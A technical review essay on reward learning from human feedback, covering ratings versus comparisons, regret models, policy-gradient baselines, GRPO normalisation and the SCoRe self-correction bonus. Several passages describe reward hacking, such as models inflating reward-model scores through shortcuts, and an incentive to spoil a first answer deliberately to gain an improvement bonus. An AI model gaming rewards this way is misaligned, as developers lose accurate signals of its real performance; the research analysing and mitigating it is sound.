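White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people should be able to tell an algorithm that both options in a comparison are bad. In their method, a person watches a short clip of an agent and puts it in a class such as "bad" or "good". The algorithm learns a reward for each step and adds these up to predict each clip's return. It then sets the boundaries between classes so that each class holds as many clips as the person put in it. If the person called 30 of 100 clips bad, the boundary for "bad" falls between the 30th and 31st lowest predicted returns. Training moves each clip's predicted return towards the class the person chose.

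Twenty people without expertise used this method, with two rating classes, and a comparison-based one for 30 minutes each to teach simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. On average they gave 14.03 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. Since a comparison involves two clips, they got through more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute. Most found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging, though they liked the two methods equally.

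The robots trained on ratings did about as well as the others or better. The evidence that they did better is thin, as it relies partly on the three most successful participants in each task and on single runs by one of the researchers. That researcher also tried two to eight classes on the running task, and three to seven worked best. White and colleagues acknowledge that raters may be inconsistent or put nearly everything in one class, and that the method is not designed to distinguish between clips in the same class.

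*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) introduces R4, an algorithm that removes the class boundaries. R4 draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared gap between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, the solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every higher-rated clip above every lower-rated one.

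With simulated ratings on six robot tasks, R4 reached higher final performance than the earlier rating method of White and colleagues and three comparison-based methods on four tasks, and at least matched them on the other two. Each method could make the same number of feedback requests, so the comparison-based methods used twice as many clips, two per request. R4 also beat White and colleagues' method in a study with eight people, who reported a light workload, averaging 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants did not give comparisons, so the study cannot show whether ratings or comparisons work better with people.

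Neither algorithm keeps the absolute information that motivated it. White and colleagues rescale the predicted returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and Kharyal and colleagues use only the ranking. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward changes neither loss. Both algorithms treat a "bad" rating as meaning that a clip is worse than the ones rated "good". This relates clips that nobody compared directly, but if every clip is bad, the learned reward will not show it.

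Fitting a reward directly to ratings does set its absolute level, but perhaps the wrong one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward so that its sum over a clip of up to 50 steps matches a rating from 1 to 10. Even the worst clip should then have a positive total. In a task that can end early, an agent could collect more reward by prolonging bad behaviour, as with the repeated 50-mark drafts. A scale from −5 to 5 would change that incentive, even if the raters' opinions of the clips stayed the same.

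Metz and colleagues also simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Feedback on groups of similar situations and actions generally gave the best results, whether it consisted of scores or comparisons. This suggests that what people judge may matter more than whether they score it or compare it, although the study used no human feedback.

### How consistent are people?

The main argument for comparisons is that people use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgements of aesthetic quality, raters' average scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave the extreme scores, 1 and 5, in 10% of cases and another in 81%. The correlation between each rater's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.714 to 0.870 with ratings and from 0.777 to 0.923 with comparisons. In the user study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants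 could choose the number of classes and used between 4 and 12.

Comparing two answers scored by the same rater removes the effect of that rater's leniency. If a lenient rater adds a point to every answer, the extra point cancels in the comparison. Comparisons lose the zero point for the same reason. A designer who wants the absolute level has to accept scores that include the rater's leniency, or estimate the leniency and remove it.

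Automated judges show a similar pattern. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) used 1,000 cases with human judgements to test models that evaluate robot behaviour. Its best small model had a correlation with the human judgements of 0.55 when it compared two attempts and 0.42 when it scored one at a time.

Comparisons are still noisy. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". That study then tested models only on the "much better" cases, which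 gives cleaner data but leaves out the close calls.

### Judging decisions instead of totals

When people compare stretches of behaviour instead of single answers, there is a further question of what they are comparing. Algorithms usually assume that people prefer the stretch with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. If chance plays no part,

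regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

V* is the value of a state to an agent that acts optimally from then on. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn rewards that sum to −2. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the steps away have a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Most people would prefer the steps towards the goal, but the usual assumption predicts indifference because the sums are equal.

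In another example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it by the end of the clip, while a second car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape gives the second car the lower sum of rewards, but it ends the clip in a much better position than it started. Negated regret equals the sum of rewards plus V*(end) − V*(start), so on this account people comparing clips also count any improvement in the agent's prospects. Knox and colleagues also define a version for tasks with chance outcomes, under which buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

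They tested the idea with a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Participants learned the rules, including the dollar value of each outcome, and then chose between short clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did, but left most of the variation unexplained.

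With roughly 18 to 90 choices between clips, rewards learned on the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often than rewards learned on the summed-reward assumption. With 180 or more choices, rewards learned on either assumption always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had chosen some of the clips specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those clips, that model did worse than random driving.

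Regret also recovers some of the information that the Bradley–Terry formula loses when it uses summed rewards. If the step penalty of −1 became a bonus of +1, an agent would do best to avoid the goal forever. For clips of equal length, the summed-reward model predicts the same choices in both cases. With the bonus, the regret model predicts that people would prefer clips in which the agent stays away from the goal, so their actual choices can rule the bonus out. Knox and colleagues proved that, with unlimited choices based on regret, their method finds a reward function with the right optimal policies, although this would not show whether the best available outcome is any good.

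### Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward

If people judge regret but the algorithm assumes summed reward, the algorithm learns something other than the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, show that it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

The baseline is the best possible result from that state, not the learner's usual result, so the best action always scores 0 and worse actions score below 0.

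The obvious way to use these scores is to take the highest-scoring action in each state. An algorithm that wrongly treats them as rewards will add them up over time and search for the policy with the highest total. Knox and colleagues proved that both approaches lead to the same behaviour if the best action in every state scores exactly 0. No action then scores above 0, so no sequence of actions can total more than 0, and an agent can always get 0 by taking the best action each time. Because the best possible future total is 0 from every state, only the immediate score affects the choice of action, whatever the discount factor.

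The mistake may even speed up learning, because these scores amount to the task's reward with the ideal shaping potential. In simulated tests, an agent learned faster from the approximate advantages than from the true reward, though it could have acted on the scores directly without further learning.

To check the theorem, Knox and colleagues learned scores from simulated regret-based choices in 90 small gridworlds. They then shifted the scores in each state so that the highest was 0. Agents performed equally well whether they acted on these scores directly or treated them as rewards.

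Without that adjustment, the zero point is again undetermined, because adding a constant to every score does not change how well the scores fit comparisons of equal-length clips. Suppose an agent is one step from its goal, again with a true penalty of 1 per step. Entering the goal scores 0 because it is optimal. Stepping back scores −2 because the agent wastes that step and the one needed to return.

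| Move | Exact advantage | With 0.5 added | With 1.5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Step back | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Return | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Step back and return | −2 | −1 | +1 |

In every column, entering the goal scores higher than stepping back, so an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action enters. An agent that maximizes the undiscounted sum of the scores also enters in the first two columns. In the last column, that agent gains 1 point each time it steps back and returns, so it never finishes.

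Conversely, if every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. Knox and colleagues predicted that the sign of the best loop's total would determine which approach did better, and tested this in 1,080 runs on the 90 gridworlds. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 runs, and 73 of these matched the prediction. The mistake was therefore usually harmless, but the worlds were tiny and the choices were simulated, and Knox and colleagues could not say what determines the sign in advance.

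They do not recommend shifting the scores by hand, because that could change the goal if people had in fact judged summed reward. They suggest including clips that continue after the episode has ended, with a fixed reward of 0 at each remaining step. This gives the comparisons a fixed reference point, and it moved the best scores closer to 0, though not all the way.

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chatbots. Developers commonly train on the score of one reply at a time and ignore the rest of the conversation, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between turns. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because the benefit of a clarifying question may not appear until the next reply. If the score is an optimal advantage, the people comparing replies have already accounted for later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. A score of 0 would then mean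 that no better reply was available, and the best possible reply to an unanswerable question would score higher than a useful but imperfect reply to an easy one. The training code is the same in both cases. Knox and colleagues offer the advantage account as an interpretation, without experiments on language models.

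## Subtracting a baseline when the policy is updated

Adding the same amount to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt does not change how well they fit people's choices. It usually doesn't affect training either, because the algorithm that updates the language model first subtracts a baseline from the scores.

### Why the baseline cancels

Let π(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a prompt, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The expected reward is

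J = Σ π(y)R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Training changes the model's parameters, which affect only the probabilities, so J rises fastest in the direction

∇J = Σ ∇π(y)R(y)

No program can go through every possible answer. But ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the model's own answers:

∇J = E[R(y)∇log π(y)]

A program can estimate this by sampling. It draws some answers and pushes up the probability of each in proportion to its reward. Subtracting a baseline b from every reward changes the average update by −b times

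Σ π(y)∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, point out that b may be random and depend on the prompt or on other sampled answers. The baseline must not depend on the answer it applies to. For example, if each answer's baseline were its own reward, every update would be zero.

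The baseline does affect the noise in the updates. In the earlier example of two equally likely options worth 101 and 99, suppose one parameter controls the choice, so that ∇log π is +0.5 for the better option and −0.5 for the worse one. With b = 100, every sample gives an update of +0.5. Without a baseline, a sample gives +50.5 or −49.5, and the program would need to average about 10,000 samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the average update.

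Williams observed in 1992 that baselines introduce no bias, according to *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013). *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that using the average return from the current state as the baseline gives almost the lowest possible noise. Subtracting that average leaves an estimate of the advantage. An agent with an absolute reward therefore usually learns from relative signals, although its goal is still the absolute reward.

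*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the cancellation on a language model that answered science questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a baseline of 0, the model learns only from its correct answers, and with a baseline of 1, only from its mistakes. Both versions performed about as well as one that used an average as the baseline, whether they trained on 8 examples or 1,024. This agrees with the theory, but an earlier study of mathematics problems found that learning only from mistakes worked better.

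One reason may be that real training programs don't fully meet the assumptions of the proof. They often generate answers with a slightly different policy from the one they are training, and correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. They clip this ratio to avoid extreme weights. Han and Hu show that the baseline no longer cancels when the ratio is clipped.

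Suppose the policy in training gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the policy that generated them gave 0.4 and 0.6. The correct weights are the ratios of these probabilities, 1.5 and 0.67. If both answers earn a reward of 1, the average update is 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.6, or zero, as it should be when the rewards are equal. Clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 changes this to −0.096, which makes the first answer less likely. Subtracting the average reward of the sampled answers removes this effect of a constant reward, but Han and Hu find that it generally leaves some bias if the program clips the weight of each token, or piece of a word, separately.

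### Comparing answers within a group

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training language models on human feedback, gets its baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the return. The critic takes a lot of memory and computation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without it. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers and gives answer i the advantage

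A(i) = [R(i) − group mean] / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. Two groups of four answers show what the formula keeps and what it discards.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.173 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.0173 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

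The group mean includes the answer's own score, which the proof does not allow, but this changes only the size of the update, and the designer can correct that with the learning rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that in a group of G answers, an answer's difference from the group mean is always (G − 1)/G times its difference from the mean of the other answers. In the first group, the best answer is 0.3 above the group mean and 0.4 above the mean of the others, a ratio of three quarters.

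Even if 0.6 is a failing grade, GRPO reinforces the best answer in the first group because the other three are worse. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed answer should never receive a positive advantage. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), however, relies on this effect to train a system that writes programs for optimisation problems, such as scheduling. It scores failures in tiers: 0 for a program that runs but gives the wrong number, −0.1 for one with no usable solution, and −0.15 for a basic syntax error. If a group scores 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.15, subtracting the mean gives the program that scored 0 an advantage of +0.0875 and the rest negative advantages.

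The policy gradient partly supports the second view, because moving probability from worse failures to milder ones raises the expected reward. But the advantage alone cannot show whether a model has started to succeed or is only failing less badly, so developers also need to track the raw scores.

When all the scores in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy update, whether the answers are all perfect or all useless. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick calculated from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more.

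### Dividing by the spread

A lead of 0.04 in the second group earns the same advantage as a lead of 0.4 in the first. This is because the division removed the size of the gain, which was still present after subtracting the mean, when the differences were 0.3 in the first group and 0.03 in the second. Unlike the subtraction, the division can change what the model is trained towards.

Bay and Yearick show that, for rewards of 1 and 0, subtracting the mean alone raises the average across problems of p, the model's chance of solving each one. With large groups, also dividing by the standard deviation raises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 4.6 at p = 0.05 and 2 at p = 0.5. A small improvement therefore counts 2.3 times as much on a problem the model solves 5% of the time as on one it solves half the time. Very easy problems get the same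 extra weight. On the mathematics problems above, dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of the training signal from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

This isn't necessarily a fault. In a simulated training run, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO, a version without the division, stalled on them. For any single problem, both measures favor a higher p. They disagree only when doing better on one problem means doing worse on another.

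With other rewards, the division can reverse the goal even for a single prompt. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that it makes models overconfident when they predict uncertain events. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and a prediction's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A prediction of 80% gets −0.50 on average and a prediction of 99% gets −0.93, so the reward favors the honest prediction. But in a group with one of each, dividing by the spread gives the prediction with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however large the gap between them. The 99% prediction gets the higher reward whenever the event happens, so its advantage averages +0.6. Each of its rare, large losses now counts no more than each of its frequent, small wins. According to *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, the update is approximately unbiased without the division.

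The division also amplifies errors in the scores. If a reward model's scores are typically off by 0.03, the winner of the second group may have scored highest by chance, but it is reinforced as strongly as the winner of the first. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) argues that the division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. In tests with a reward model trained on comparisons, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. With reliable right-or-wrong rewards, it made little difference. *Part I* (2025), which tested common techniques for training models to reason, found that leaving out the division made training more stable when the scores were very concentrated, as with easy problems.

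Removing the division can worsen results when a model has several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. Over five runs, ordinary GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time on average. Without the division, the figure was 0%, although accuracy fell only from 30.2% to 29.3%. Normalising each reward separately gave the best results, with 81% for format and 32.8% for accuracy.

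Dividing by the spread also doesn't correct the errors from using the group mean as a baseline. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, a correct answer has a true advantage of 0.05. But any group of eight that contains a mistake has a mean of at most 0.875, so a correct answer in it is at least 0.125 above the mean. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that this kind of overestimate on very easy prompts remains after the division. This result is consistent with the baseline proof because groups without a mistake contribute zeros, which bring the overall average back down.

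### Ranks instead of scores

Some methods deliberately discard the size of the gain. According to *G3PO* (2026), GOPO ranks the answers in a group and gives them evenly spaced advantages from +2 to −2. In a group of four, these are always 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, whatever the scores. The argument is that reward models learn from comparisons and are better at ordering answers than at measuring them. But the size of a difference is still informative, and ranking treats a lead of 3 points, which predicts a near-unanimous preference, the same as a lead of 0.1, which predicts a nearly even split.

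Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, reward each answer with the share of its group that it matches or beats, then subtract the group's average. In both groups in the table, three answers would get −0.06 and one would get +0.19. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with very large groups and no penalty for drifting from the original model, the updated model wins at least half of its comparisons with the previous version. In their experiments, the method beat GRPO on human-preference tasks and depended less on the size of the reward model.

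*From Absolute to Relative*, posted in January 2026, uses ranks mainly to get a training signal from groups of answers with equal scores. In its GRPO training run, fewer than 40% of prompts late in training still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. The paper therefore uses a ranking model that takes four answers together and puts them in order. A program then adjusts the order so that correct answers come before wrong ones, and much shorter correct answers come before longer correct ones.

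The "hybrid" version of the method adds a small bonus to the right-or-wrong score:

0.1 × tanh(lowest rank / answer's rank − 1)

Because tanh levels off at 1, the bonus stays below 0.1. With four ranks, the bonuses are about 0.100, 0.076, 0.032 and 0. Four correct answers now have different scores, but subtracting the mean gives the lower two negative advantages, which would train the model to avoid them. To limit this, the method raises any correct answer's advantage that is below −0.001 to −0.001, and lowers any wrong answer's advantage that is above +0.001 to +0.001. The "pure" version drops the right-or-wrong score and spaces the rewards evenly from 1 for the best rank to 0 for the worst.

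The paper trained two models on mathematics and logic problems. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Maths, 1.5B model | Logic, 1.5B model | Maths, 8B model | Logic, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3 | 7.4 | 61.6 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Dr. GRPO | 53.7 | 11.7 | 63.0 | 49.0 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| Hybrid ranks | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
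| Pure ranks | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |

The hybrid version beat all three alternatives in every column, and its answers were shorter. However, it also used the judgements of a trained ranking model and a preference for shorter answers, which the alternatives lacked, so the results do not isolate the effect of ranking.

A test on writing tasks comes closer, because it used the same reward models with and without ranking. Converting their scores to ranks raised the overall writing score from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Switching to the paper's own ranking model raised it to 81.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from switching models, and ranking alone added about a point.

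### Stored answers as a baseline

A baseline can also come from answers that the model gave before reinforcement learning began. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, sample up to five answers to each prompt from the starting model, score them, and store the scores. During training, each new answer earns

contrastive reward = score of new answer − average score of stored answers

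Shen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on this contrastive reward and compared it with one trained on ordinary scores. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people decided the cases where it called a tie or was inconsistent. The contrastive model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 17.7 percentage points on harmlessness, 28 on summaries and 6.1 on a separate safety dataset. More stored answers generally helped. The lead on summaries was only 3 points with one stored answer, which makes a noisy baseline. With another starting model, the method cut the average success rate of attempts to elicit dangerous answers from 11.6% to 4.3%, but barely changed the score on a general conversation test, at 6.90 out of 10 against 6.88.

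By the baseline proof, the subtraction should not have changed the average update at all. PPO training usually adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but this makes no difference either. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a known formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

best π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

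Here π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. Subtracting b from every reward for a prompt multiplies the right side by exp(−b/β) for every answer. This factor cancels because the probabilities must add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely, have rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 1, the best policy gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%. Subtracting 5 from both rewards changes them to −4 and −5 but leaves these probabilities unchanged.

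Wang and colleagues subtracted a reference score from each reward and found no change in performance, whereas Shen and colleagues found that it helped. One possible reason is less noise, since the centred rewards may be easier for a critic to predict. Another is that Shen and colleagues also multiplied the contrastive reward by a changing factor to keep its average equal to that of the original reward. Multiplying the reward by 4 has the same effect as dividing the drift penalty by 4, which does change the best policy. In the example, it would shift the probabilities from 73% and 27% to 98% and 2%. Shen and colleagues suggest that their reward also gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, but subtracting the same number from the reward for every answer to a prompt cannot do that on average.

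### Bending the score around a reference

Later methods do more than subtract. They put the difference from the reference through a curve, a cap or a threshold, which can change the goal. Suppose a model must settle on one of two writing styles for two prompts. Style A scores 10 points above the reference on the first prompt and 1 below it on the second, while Style B scores 1 above it on both. These are the totals under four versions of the reward:

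| Reward for each prompt | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Score minus reference | 9 | 2 |
| Same, clipped to between −2 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sign only, +1 or −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Log-sigmoid, log σ(score minus reference) | −1.31 | −0.63 |

Style A is best in the first row and Style B is best in the others. This change is a loss if the 10 points reflect a brilliant answer, but it is what the designer wants if Style A exploits a blind spot in the reward model.

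Wang and colleagues chose the log-sigmoid because, under the Bradley–Terry formula, σ(score minus reference) is the probability that people would prefer the answer to the reference. Few people could tell apart two answers that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. But with ordinary scores and a β of 1, training multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by ten. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is 1.01. The model therefore gains little from improving answers that are already good, and much more from improving poor ones.

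For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers to the same prompt. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Models trained this way won more comparisons at every level of drift from the starting model. They also relied less on shortcuts that the reward models scored highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling users to consult a professional. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference made performance worse. Scores from paired comparisons have no fixed zero, so the curve would level off at an arbitrary point for each prompt.

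In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use σ(score minus reference) itself as the reward, which keeps it between 0 and 1. They used PPO to train a 2-billion-parameter model with several versions of the reward. An AI judge then compared the trained models with the starting model, adjusting for length, and scored them on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

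| Reward | Win rate against starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Ordinary score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped around a running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid around a reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid around a reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The ordinary score led to severe reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without giving better answers. The sigmoid prevented this, but rescaling the scores did nearly as well without any reference answer. Keeping the reward within limits may therefore matter more than comparing against a reference answer. Clipping did not help, perhaps because its limits rose along with the running mean. The penalty for drifting was weak in these runs, and Fu and colleagues found that a stronger one also reduced hacking.

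They acknowledge that the sigmoid barely improves the best performance a model reaches during training. Its main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer has more time to stop training. The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic for extreme rewards to disrupt.

*Echo-N1* (2025) reports a similar result from training a model for emotional conversation. With a reward model's ordinary scores, reward hacking began after about 3,000 samples. Rewarding the estimated probability that a response beats a stored good answer reduced the hacking. This reward again applies a curve to the comparison with a reference, so the result is not evidence that subtraction alone reduces hacking.

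### When a mediocre answer gets in the way

Because the update compares each answer with the model's current average, a mediocre answer can attract probability that should go to a better one. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this in a simplified model of policy-gradient training. When answers are unrelated to one another, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate

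π(y) × [R(y) − average reward]

Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average is −0.62. The best answer's growth rate is 0.01 × 1.62, or 0.016, and the mediocre answer's is 0.2 × 1.42, or 0.284. The mediocre answer gains so quickly that the best one loses probability at first. Once the mediocre answer dominates, the average is close to 0.8, so the policy changes slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

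Some errors in the reward function are helpful. If the mediocre answer is wrongly given −1, the model never gets stuck on it and finds the best answer sooner. Other errors are harmless, such as a wrong score for an answer that the model almost never gives, or a wrong score that is below the current average anyway. Harmful errors include scoring a bad answer above the best one and, less obviously, giving a middling score to a bad answer that is more common than the best one.

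The usual test of a reward model measures how often it ranks answers correctly and treats every mistake as equally bad. Shang and colleagues proposed a version that ignores a mistake if the rejected answers score below the language model's average. To compare the two measures, they trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the ground truth. Their version usually better predicted how much the language models improved, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

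They also tested partial credit by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the answer with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction, and the other gave a point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start of training, the model with partial credit sometimes learned only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

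All-or-nothing rewards also have a weakness, because a model that never follows both instructions scores zero on every answer in every group. In some of the experiments, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed. Shang and colleagues cite other research in which a model that almost never succeeded did best when it was trained first with partial credit and later with all-or-nothing rewards.

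## Rewarding language models for improvement between attempts and steps

A language model can also be rewarded for improving on its own earlier work, for instance by correcting its first answer or taking a step that makes a right answer more likely. Because the model produces this baseline itself, unlike a stored reference answer, it may be able to get more reward by making the baseline worse.

### Two attempts at one problem

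In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to correct its own mistakes without anyone pointing them out. The model solves a mathematics problem and then receives an instruction that begins "There might be an error in the solution above". The instruction is the same whether or not the solution is right, so the model has to decide whether to change anything. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

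Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, solved 52.6% of 500 test problems on its first attempt but only 41.4% on its second. On the second attempt, it corrected a wrong answer on 4.6% of the problems but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 15.8%.

Kumar and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to reward the model for the correctness of its second answer. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them did not widen. The same network writes both answers, and it learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. On the training problems, this can earn as much reward as learning to correct mistakes. A model that solves 90% of the problems on its first attempt and changes nothing gets the same final score as one that solves 50% at first and reaches 90% through corrections. Only the second model has learned something that helps when its first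 answer to a new problem is wrong.

Fine-tuning the model to imitate successful corrections did little better. The best version Kumar and colleagues trained gained 1.8 points between attempts. The fine-tuned models mostly made small edits or none. One became better at correcting a fixed set of the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own.

### The SCoRe bonus

Their own method, SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning), has two stages. In the first stage, only the second answer earns a reward, and a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model therefore cannot do well just by improving its first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for improvement:

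reward for first attempt = r₁

reward for second attempt = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 10, the value Kumar and colleagues used, correcting a wrong answer earns 11 points, keeping a right answer earns 1, and replacing a right answer with a wrong one loses 10.

The table gives accuracy on the 500 test problems in per cent, including versions of SCoRe with one part removed.

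| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| Single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

The change in accuracy between attempts rose by 15.6 points, from −11.2 to +4.4. Of that gain, 14.4 points came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although it also had fewer wrong answers to correct.

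Removing the bonus lowered the second-attempt score by 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. This is weak evidence for the bonus in particular. The evidence for the whole method is stronger, because the method also worked with a different Gemini model on HumanEval, a programming test. It raised the gain between attempts on that test from 3.0 to 12.2 points.

### Spoiling the first attempt

A reward for improvement can give a model a reason to start badly. If only the gain counts, a model that scores 10 and then 80 earns 70, while one that scores 60 and then 80 earns 20. SCoRe also rewards the quality of each answer, but whether that is enough depends on α. Adding up all the rewards gives

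r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

The first attempt has a weight of 1 − α. If α is above 1, this weight is negative, so a worse first attempt increases the total.

| Reward | 10, then 80 | 60, then 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain only | 70 | 20 |
| Total with α = 0.5 | 125 | 150 |
| Total with α = 1 | 160 | 160 |
| Total with α = 10 | 790 | 340 |

With right-or-wrong scores and α = 10, a deliberate mistake followed by a correction would earn 11 in total, and two right answers would earn 2.

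Kumar and colleagues avoid this by using only the immediate reward for each attempt instead of the sum, which amounts to a discount factor of 0 between attempts. The first answer is credited only with r₁, so a deliberate mistake just loses a point. The bonus applies to the second answer, when the model can no longer change the first.

While the model writes its second answer, r₁ is fixed, so the term −αr₁ is a baseline that cancels out of the average update. A right second answer earns 11 more than a wrong one whether the first answer was wrong (11 versus 0) or right (1 versus −10).

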